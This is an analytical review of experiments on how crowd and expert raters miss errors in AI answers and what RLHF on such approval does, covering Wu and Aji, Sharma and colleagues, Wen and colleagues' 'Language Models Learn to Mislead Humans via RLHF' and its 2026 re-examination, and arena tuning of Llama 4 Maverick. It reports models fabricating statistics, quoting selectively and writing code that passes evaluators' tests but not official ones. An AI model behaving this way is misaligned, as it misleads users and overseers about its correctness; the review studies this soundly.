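In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. The answers were correct, contained factual errors (one minor, about three minor or about three major), or had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit their type. They excluded mathematics and coding because such answers take extra effort to evaluate, so the test leaves out some of the questions that arena voters find hardest to judge.

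The crowd voters were 377 workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. All had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They compared every version of each answer with every other version in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. They could choose either answer or a tie, but had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts also judged 200 of the comparisons and spent about two minutes on each. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

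Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings on the same 400-point scale as the arena's. The table shows the win rates that these ratings predict for the correct answer, counting a tie as half a win.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long, one minor error | 52% | 54% |
| Long | Long, about three minor errors | 58% | 69% |
| Long | Long, about three major errors | 59% | 83% |
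| Short | Short, about three major errors | 55% | 76% |
| Short | Long, about three major errors | 42% | 69% |

In the third row, GPT-4 wrote both answers at the same length, so their appearance should have given little hint about which was right. If so, the crowd's 59% implies a checking rate of about 19%, and the experts' 83% implies about 65%.

Readers could spot the major errors without looking anything up. One answer, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Many of the crowd's mistakes therefore probably came from careless reading. The minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, such as a meditation teacher who doesn't exist. Even the experts barely penalised an answer for a single minor error, perhaps because it made little difference to someone looking for ways to relax.

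Length made a larger difference to the crowd than accuracy. The crowd's ratings predict that the longer answer would win 67% of the time when both answers were correct, and 58% of the time when the longer one contained about three major errors and the shorter one none. The experts' ratings favour the short correct answer, but each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so that result could be due to chance. The crowd and the experts agreed on individual comparisons only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

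### Asking people to look for errors

A voter may notice an error and still choose the longer answer because it is more useful overall. Wu and Aji therefore also asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For accuracy, the crowd gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with about three major errors a rating of 955. With an 8-point gap, workers would be expected to call the correct answer more accurate only 51% of the time, so most of them had apparently not noticed the errors.

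In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked for errors even more directly and also varied the tone of the answers. They had five models (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B, Llama 2 13B and two versions of Cohere's Command) summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and used other instructions to request simple or complex language.

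Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 answers with AI models and recruited raters through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. One group scored the answers for overall quality. Another looked for seven types of error and was told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. A third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Because the instructions given to the models might have changed how many mistakes they made, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

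| Instruction to the model | Answers the crowd marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong | Estimated share of wrong answers the crowd missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | at least 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | at least 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | at least 76% |

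The last column uses the other two to estimate the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct. The estimate assumes that the 300 checked answers were typical and that every answer the crowd marked as wrong was wrong. If the crowd also marked some correct answers as wrong, the true rate is higher than the estimate. The table excludes refusals, which made up 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.

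The crowd missed errors most often in assertive answers. It marked a smaller share of assertive answers than cautious ones as wrong, although the researchers found more errors in the assertive ones. The researchers' percentages correspond to only 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious tone and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, so that difference could be due to chance. The crowd's rates are based on several times as many answers, and its tendency to mark fewer errors in assertive answers is clearer.

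Tone may not be the whole explanation. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, so the two sets could have contained different kinds of mistakes. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they expected to find when they checked the answers. A cleaner test would present the same claims in both tones.

In this experiment, four people generally assessed each answer, and Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict. If one rater found a false date and the other three didn't, the answer counted as correct. The crowd's false positive rate is therefore the rate for group verdicts, and individual raters may have caught more errors than it suggests.

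To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question in an earlier part of the study, and raters scored these misplaced answers lower more than 97% of the time. As in *RSI Arena*, passing such a test is evidence that raters read the answers, but not that they can find errors. Raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although appearing under the wrong question does not make a true statement false. They seem to have trusted an answer's facts less once they disliked the answer.

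This could also favour assertive answers. Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean either that people liked answers because they sounded assertive or that they thought good answers sounded more assertive. But the hidden instructions deliberately changed the tone, and answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores, which suggests that tone had some influence. Refusals may explain part of the drop.

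Factual errors had a fairly small effect on overall quality scores. In the earlier part of the study, which covered 900 answers, a refusal to answer lowered the score much more than a factual error did. The people who looked for errors also gave overall scores, and their scores depended more on the errors they had marked than did the scores of people who only rated quality. Arena voters are closer to the second group, because they don't go through a list of errors before choosing.

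### When people know that an answer is false

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed participants two ChatGPT answers about a recent event that the model had no information about. One answer included a warning that it might be uninformed, and the other gave false information. The instructions explained this before participants chose the answer they preferred, so they didn't need to detect the errors themselves.

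In the first version of this experiment, 71 people made five choices each and chose the false answer in 247 of 355 cases (70%). In the second version, participants also had to decide afterwards whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true or false, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. This made little difference, as the 80 participants chose the false answer in 273 of 400 cases (68%).

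Most people who chose a false answer knew what they had chosen. They judged the follow-up sentence correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. People who chose the admission of ignorance were correct 92% of the time.

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues treated the 400 choices as independent in their statistical test, although each person made five. Even if each participant had chosen the same type of answer all five times, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the false answer would still have a majority. Their breakdowns by education and gender are less reliable because the counts add up to slightly more than 400 and some groups contain only a few people.

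Pasch's arena data also showed a low win rate for such admissions, but did not show whether the voters had been fooled. Here, people with no reason to be fooled still preferred an invented answer to no answer.

It is hard to say what the participants valued in the false answers. They had not asked the questions and had no use for the information, so an invented result did them no harm. A person who needed to know the result of an election might choose differently. Some participants may have simply compared two pieces of writing and preferred the fuller one. In their feedback, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance.

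A related pair of experiments suggests that people's preferences can change when they expect a question about the facts. Participants saw the same ChatGPT answer with and without markings, which put true statements in bold and underlined them, and crossed out false ones in grey. In the first experiment, 60% of 370 choices favoured the unmarked text, which some participants found neater. In the second, a different group knew that a question about the facts would follow, and 51% of 375 choices favoured the unmarked text.

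An admission of ignorance and a falsehood are not strictly a mixed pair, because neither agrees with the known facts. But the experiment is a case where a low checking rate would not mean that voters had missed the errors. Its participants knew the answer was false and chose it anyway, whereas Wu and Aji's question about accuracy suggests that their workers mostly failed to notice the errors.

### Misconceptions that are harder to recognise

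A false claim is much easier to recognise when it is absurd. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how judgements change as claims become more plausible. They collected 266 misconceptions, asked Claude 2 how likely each was to be true, and used its estimates to sort them into eight levels of difficulty. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space.

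For each misconception, crowd workers saw a message in which a user stated the false belief and asked for a comment. They then chose between a reply that explained why the belief was wrong and one that argued persuasively that it was right. Five workers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 choices. Sharma and colleagues wanted to learn how well people can supervise a model on unfamiliar subjects, so they told the workers not to check facts with outside sources.

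The false replies had an unusual advantage. Sharma and colleagues took a version of Claude 1.3 that had been trained only to be helpful and told it to deceive people subtly. They generated 4,096 replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the truthful replies. An ordinary model that makes a mistake would rarely argue for it so skilfully, so these false replies are closer to the most persuasive wrong answers of their day than to typical ones.

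The workers still preferred the truthful replies overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues plot these results without stating the percentages, but they give figures for the reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on human judgements. The model usually scored a truthful reply higher if it explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. When the truthful reply only said something like "I don't think that's right", the false reply scored higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. Wu and Aji's experiment also showed that a correct answer could lose to a false one if it offered little else.

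The difficulty levels are rough. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so the claims in most levels were almost equally easy for it to reject. People may find different claims difficult. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the statements may be true. A few of the hardest are at least open to debate, such as the claim that human diets are worse than they used to be because of processed food, so some workers who sided with the "false" reply may have had good reason to.

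#### Selecting the best of 4,096 replies

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the Claude 2 reward model, rather than a person, would select a truthful reply from many. They again generated 4,096 replies to each misconception from the model they had told to deceive. Some of these replies contradicted the misconception despite the instruction. For each misconception, they used best-of-N sampling to select the reply that the reward model scored highest, and Claude 2 judged whether that reply clearly refuted the misconception.

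The researchers compared the Claude 2 reward model with a hypothetical perfect selector that would always choose a truthful reply if there was one. On the hardest misconceptions, the perfect selector would still end up with a false reply about 25% of the time, because none of the 4,096 replies was truthful. The reward model ended up with a false reply about 75% of the time. When a truthful reply was available, the reward model therefore chose one only about a third of the time. These shares are approximate because each difficulty level contains only about 33 misconceptions.

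Selecting replies with the reward model reduced the number of false replies across the whole set. It worked better when Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation. Because that request added no information about the misconceptions, at least some of the original failures must have come from the kind of reply the reward model scored highly by default, not from an inability to tell the replies apart.

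#### Plausible errors from newer models

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied how well people spot errors that models made on their own. They compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included addition, anagrams and science questions, and asked people to judge the outputs. The older models often avoided questions, while the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. People frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions.

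Zhou and colleagues found no range of question difficulty, however low, in which people could rely on either the model to make no mistakes or a human judge to catch them. Their test is more natural than Sharma and colleagues' because nobody told the models to deceive. But it resembles judging a single answer right or wrong more than it resembles an arena vote, in which a voter can compare two answers and may notice where they disagree.

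### Code that people could run

Programmers can test whether code works, which should make errors easier to find. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 12 programmers the chance to do so while comparing answers to eight questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. For each question, participants compared the answer the site's users had accepted with one from the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. Seven participants were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one worked in the software industry.

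Participants rated both answers before choosing the one they preferred. They could run code, read documentation and search the web, but they could not search for the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes for the whole set and could skip unfamiliar topics. They completed about five questions on average, which left roughly four minutes for each pair of answers.

The 12 participants in a study by Kabir and colleagues failed to recognise wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. All of them had run or tested code from at least one answer, and seven said they had searched for terms they didn't know. Asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relationship between expertise and missed errors, but with so few participants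 they could easily have missed one.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. This is weak evidence that errors made an answer more attractive, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. If participants had seen every question equally often and ignored correctness when they preferred ChatGPT, about 63% of those answers would have been wrong. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in only about 20 of the 56 pairs, and with so few choices, a share as high as 77% would occur by chance about one time in six.

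Kabir and colleagues don't report how often a wrong answer beat a right one, which is the more useful figure, but their results allow an estimate. If participants saw all eight questions equally often, about 35 of the 56 pairs included a wrong ChatGPT answer. If the accepted human answers were correct, each of those pairs had one right and one wrong answer, and participants chose the wrong one in about 15 of them, or 43%. In Arena's mathematics data, voters failed to choose the right answer in 26% of such pairs. The estimate for code is too uncertain to show that programmers did worse, but it provides no evidence that access to testing tools made wrong answers win only rarely.

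On average, participants rated the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and the ChatGPT answers 3.2, and ten of the twelve named correctness as a reason for their preferences. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when finding them would have required running a program or reading long documentation. A test that takes one click is probably much more useful than one that requires setting up a project.

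Kabir and colleagues counted a ChatGPT answer as wrong if it contained any factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error. They drew the eight answers from a sample of 517, of which 52% were wrong by that standard. A participant could reasonably prefer an answer with working code and one misused term, so the standard makes some choices look worse than they were. The same would happen in an arena if a grader treated every small error as decisive.

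### Checking, time and pay

The experiments gave people very different opportunities and reasons to look for errors.

| Study | Outside checks | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Instructed not to use them | No limit reported | Not reported |
| Wu and Aji, crowd workers | No rule reported | At least 20 seconds per pair | Not reported |
| Hosking and colleagues, quality raters | No instruction to check | Typically under 1.5 minutes per pair | £0.30 per pair |
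| Hosking and colleagues, error raters | Instructed to use Google or Wikipedia | Typically under 3 minutes per pair | £0.60 per pair |
| Kabir and colleagues | Encouraged, with some sites excluded | 20 minutes for up to eight pairs | Not reported |
| Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues | Unnecessary for the choice | About 3 minutes for five pairs | $0.50 in total |

The times for Hosking and colleagues are calculated from the pay per pair and the median hourly earnings, which were above £13.

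Only Sharma and colleagues set out to prevent checking altogether. Their main text describes restricted access to the internet, while the appendix describes an instruction not to check facts. Someone who works on their own computer can easily ignore such an instruction, so it probably discouraged checking rather than preventing it. If some workers looked things up, people relying only on what they knew would have done worse than the results suggest.

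No study reports paying participants more for correct judgements. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues came closest by imposing a 30-second wait after a wrong answer to the follow-up question, but the wait did not depend on which of the two answers people had preferred. Hosking and colleagues instructed raters to look up facts but paid them per pair of answers, so a rater who spent ten minutes confirming a date earned less per hour than one who guessed. Their raters typically spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking both for seven types of error, which left little time to look up facts.

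The high false positive rate shows what happens when people get a fixed fee for a quick judgement. They might have found many more errors with a bonus for accuracy, so the rate does not show that people cannot recognise false statements in assertive answers. Sharma and colleagues' design comes closer to measuring what people can recognise without help, although it too offered no reward for effort.

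Kabir and colleagues' participants had the best conditions for checking and still missed 39% of the wrong answers. They knew they were assessing correctness, they had programming experience, and a researcher was going to ask about their decisions afterwards. But four minutes is short for testing two unfamiliar pieces of code. We can't tell from the study whether 20 minutes per question would have removed most of the errors or only a few.

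### How far the results apply to arena voters

Arena volunteers have no financial reason to rush. They can spend an hour on one pair or vote immediately, and nobody tells them to look for errors. Many also have a reason to care about the answer. Someone who wants to fix a program will often try the code before or after voting, whereas a paid worker reading about stress or product descriptions gains nothing from a correct answer.

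Some evidence suggests that paid crowds understate how well volunteers recognize correct answers. Wu and Aji's paid workers would choose a correct answer over an equally long one with major errors only 59% of the time, while Arena's volunteers chose the right answer in 74% of mixed mathematics pairs. The volunteers may have cared more or known more about their own questions. Right answers in the arena may also have looked better, which Wu and Aji's design largely ruled out in their test. The two sets of questions are too different for a firm comparison.

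In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the people who judged the replies had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Arena voters usually judge answers to their own prompts, so a truthful answer that contradicts a false belief in the prompt could lose more votes there.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in 15,000 existing comparisons from crowd workers who had been talking to Anthropic's models. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, and truthfulness also helped a reply win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement gives a reply an advantage but does not decide most choices. GPT-4 had no answer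 key, so the estimate for truthfulness is less certain.

The share of wrong answers also differs between these experiments and Arena. Five of Kabir and colleagues' eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, and every pair in Sharma and colleagues' experiment contained a false reply. Mixed pairs made up only 23% of Arena's mathematics prompts, so we can't apply the experiments' failure rates to all arena votes.

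It is less clear whether the errors in these experiments were easier or harder to detect than those in an arena today. Advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day is easier to reject than most mistakes a current model would make. The false arguments that Sharma and colleagues selected from thousands of attempts were probably harder to detect than ordinary model mistakes at the time, but newer models may write equally persuasive text without selection. If models now fail mainly on difficult questions, the results broken down by question difficulty are more relevant than the averages.

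The effects of length and tone seem the most likely to carry over to arena votes. Longer answers won more often in Wu and Aji's controlled comparisons, even when they contained major errors, and they also win more often in the arena. The evidence on assertive wording is weaker because the content changed along with the tone, but it is consistent with the small advantage that Findeis and colleagues found for confident answers in the arena. Participants in these experiments did not write their own prompts, so the size of either effect on a volunteer's own question is unknown.

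## What happens when models are trained on crowd approval

Training a model on people's approval can make its answers more accurate, more appealing or both. To tell which, researchers have to measure approval and correctness before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) for a small language model trained with Chatbot Arena votes, and reported that its wrong answers became more convincing while its accuracy hardly changed. In 2026, three other researchers re-ran part of the experiment and found serious faults in the training that change what the result means.

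### Two tasks with known answers

The first task came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). For each question, three to five people with no time limit had decided which of four answers was correct. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between the two and argue for its choice.

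The second task was to write Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

Both language models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate example answers and then applied RLHF, with a different reward in each of three runs:

- For the first run on QuALITY, they trained a reward model on 38,716 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and the users' choices between them.
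- For the second run on QuALITY, they trained a reward model on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task. The people who made those judgements had no time limit.
- For code, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed its two easiest tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

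### Evaluators who earned more for being right

Wen and colleagues then recruited people to judge answers the models gave before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had screened both groups in a practice round, dropping people who, for example, agreed with every argument.

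The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage on the screen. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. They earned $9 if they were certain and right, and $1 if they were certain and wrong. Paying for accuracy gave these evaluators an incentive to check, and none of the earlier experiments reported offering one. But at 240 words a minute, a person gets through about a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so the readers could search for the relevant part but not read everything.

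Evaluators stated how confident they were that an answer was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval.

| Reward used in RLHF | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
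| Two easiest tests (code) | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three runs. If it had not changed at all, about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points of approval in the first row would have gone to wrong answers. For code, practically all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Evaluators misjudged nearly half of the answers after the model was trained on the arena-based reward, which is only slightly better than random guessing, and more than half after it was trained on the task-specific reward.

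Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increases. This leaves roughly 100 questions per row, so each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The increases are too large to be due to chance alone, but their exact size is uncertain.

Carelessness doesn't explain the increases in errors either. The readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more tests. With the arena-based reward, 76% of evaluators made more errors on the answers written after RLHF, so a few gullible people don't account for the average increase.

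### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the later version's inventions more convincing. The earlier version's were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. In one case, the later version supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted it, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The later version also contradicted itself less often and quoted real passages selectively, which made errors harder to find even for someone who looked up the quotation.

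The programs changed in a similar way. On one problem, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Incorrect programs written after RLHF also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

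As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers. On a sample of 160 questions, accuracy rose and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with imperfect rewards. They concluded that the imperfect rewards had taught the models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses.

They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Theirs did little better than guessing on the programs from ordinary RLHF.

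### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment. When they re-ran the training with the arena-based reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, much as in the original. But their trained models each chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

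The code revealed two likely causes. First, the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

Second, the software cut each story off after about 480 tokens, so the language model was trained on only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. These figures are a model's estimate, but GPT-4o picked the correct answer from the full story at least 92% of the time, so it was accurate enough for the task.

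These numbers limit how accurate the model could become. If it answered the remaining 13% of questions perfectly and guessed on the other 87%, its accuracy would be 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 57%, unless the wording of the questions revealed the answer. Reading carefully could therefore gain the model very little, and the reward model could not have detected the improvement. Only a more persuasive argument could raise the reward. The control run with correct rewards presumably had the same limit, so it can't show how far accuracy would have risen with the full text.

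### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. With the arena-type reward, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. A separate training curve in their appendix rises from 36% to 70%. It starts below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because answers cut off for lack of space counted as wrong.

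The repaired reward model's instructions also describe labels that mark each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether the words appear in the story. These labels would have alerted the model to fabricated quotations, one of the tricks that had fooled people in the original experiment.

To see how much the missing text had mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the new order of reasoning but went back to the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text was the main reason the model hadn't learned to answer correctly.

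They also report no reward hacking in this run, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. That definition is too narrow to rule it out, since the reward still rose with hardly any gain in accuracy. Wen and colleagues had described the same pattern in their own results, where approval rose instead of reward. Only human evaluators could have shown whether the answers from this run had become more convincing.

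Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their computing budget allowed only a few runs, each of which needed eight specialised processors for about three days, so they did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward or on the programming task, or separate the effect of the newer model from that of reasoning first. Their result shows that training on this kind of reward can make a model much more accurate when the reward model has the means to check. It doesn't show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong became more convincing too. A user who trusted the model more because of its better record might also be less likely to question those answers.

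The faults in the programming task were milder. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could push a model towards dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability. Nobody knows how much of the higher false positive rate the limit explains without a new run.

### Was the missing story a bug?

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people who supervise AI models often can't check a long document in the time they have, and because the human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. They also defended the shortened inputs as common in training software and hard to avoid for companies with less computing power.

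Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice and that the earlier judges had other aids for checking an argument. This objection seems right, since the paper presents its method as ordinary RLHF, and a developer who noticed that the model wasn't given most of the text would normally fix that before training. The reward model also had less information than the evaluators it stood in for, who had the passage in front of them.

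The missing story is less artificial if the experiment is taken as a model of arena voting. Someone who asks an arena whether two medicines interact sees no reference text beside the answers, and a reward model trained on the vote receives only the conversation. Lang and colleagues' theory of evaluators with a limited view covers the same kind of case. The analogy is imperfect because a large reward model may contain a good deal of medical knowledge, but general knowledge can't reveal what happened in an unfamiliar short story. The original experiment is therefore closest to training on questions that neither the voter nor the reward model can check, and the repaired one is closest to training on questions that the reward model can check.

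Nobody has disputed the human measurements, even after the re-examination. Evaluators who had the passage and earned more for being right accepted 47% of the model's wrong answers before its training and 70% afterward. A model that learned to score well with an uninformed reward model also became better at fooling informed people who had played no part in its training. How often this happens in a well-built training process remains unknown. The faults affect the programming result less, but the reward in that experiment was a rule based on two easy tests, so the result is evidence about shallow checking in general and not about votes.

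### Do reward models copy people's leanings or amplify them?

A reward model might reproduce the voters' taste for long or well-formatted answers, or exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of models and people on five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, for example by turning a plain sentence about exercise into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a normal one. Both answers in each pair were therefore rewrites, so a preference between them could not come from the rewriting itself. Each feature had 100 questions, and those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

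Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of human preferences, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of answer pairs on average. The models tended to favour answers that exaggerated a feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12).

The averages hide large differences between the features:

| Feature | Reward models compared with people |
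|---|---|
| Structure | About the same strong preference; conflict on roughly 15% of pairs |
| Sycophancy | Similar or slightly weaker preference; conflict on about 41% |
| Length | Substantial conflict |
| Jargon | Much stronger preference; conflict on over half |
| Vagueness | Much stronger preference; conflict on over half |

The rate of conflict between people and a reward model does not by itself show whether the model amplifies human leanings. If each picked the sycophantic answer half the time, for unrelated reasons, they would disagree on 50% of pairs even though they favored flattery equally. The reward models matched the overall human leaning on sycophancy, though not pair by pair, and amplified the human leanings on jargon and vagueness.

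The training data may be part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices that the reward models had learned from. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

A reward model can magnify even a slight preference, such as the 54.4% preference for jargon. A model that learned exactly this preference would score the answer with jargon higher by ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. Though the difference is small, if two answers were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would rank first every time, not 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues count which answer scores higher and ignore the margin, so their comparison would show a strong bias even in a model that had learned the preference exactly.

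Language models used as judges showed some of the same leanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on new pairs that ranked a good answer above a wordier, vaguer or otherwise exaggerated version of a worse one. The average rate at which the models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose by 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not favored too strongly before. The models' scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

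These results don't measure factual accuracy. The rewriting was supposed to leave the substance unchanged, so most pairs tested presentation, not whether a model would choose a false answer over a true one. The reward models had also learned mainly from preference data other than arena votes. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, where the false answers were known, a reward model often picked a persuasive false reply from thousands of candidates.

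### Fine-tuning on arena data

The fine-tuning experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested whether the gains from arena data extended beyond arena-style prompts. Singh and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, with arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They measured each version's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 arena-style prompts and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

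| Share of arena data | Win rate on arena-style prompts | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Most of the gain in win rate came with the first 30% of arena data. The model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, did not improve. The drop of 2.1 points in the middle row is probably real, since the test has about 14,000 questions, but the drop of 0.6 points in the last row could be chance. These scores are weak evidence that arena data made the model less accurate, but they do show that a model can win much more often on arena-style prompts without knowing more.

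This is the only arena case with a measure of correctness, MMLU. But MMLU tests choosing from four options, which is very different from writing an answer, and Singh and colleagues did not check the answers to the arena-style prompts for errors. A model could keep its MMLU score and still start inventing details in its written answers.

The win rate also came from GPT-4o's judgments rather than people's, so Arena objects that the experiment is no evidence of gains on its own leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on this test set closely match the arena's. That match is reassuring for ordinary models, but less so for a model trained on arena data, whose answers GPT-4o might prefer for reasons people don't share.

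Familiarity with arena prompts may explain some of the gain, and it would also help on the arena itself. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the arena prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer with last month's prompts can therefore prepare for some of next month's, regardless of how people voted on them.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's customised version of Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest known case of a company tuning a model for arena voters. In its April 2025 announcement, reproduced by Willison, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was in second place. After LMArena added the version that people could download, that version ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

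Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name but did not point out that the results differed from those of the free version.

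The two models shared a name but ranked thirty places apart, probably at least partly because voters were responding to presentation. Arena's experimental adjustment for tone and emoji lowered the customised version's rating, which fits this explanation. But nobody outside Meta knows how the company tuned that version. Meta may have trained it on arena votes, on other ratings or on examples of chatty answers. Since Meta tested 27 private versions before the launch, it could also have used the votes simply to choose among them.

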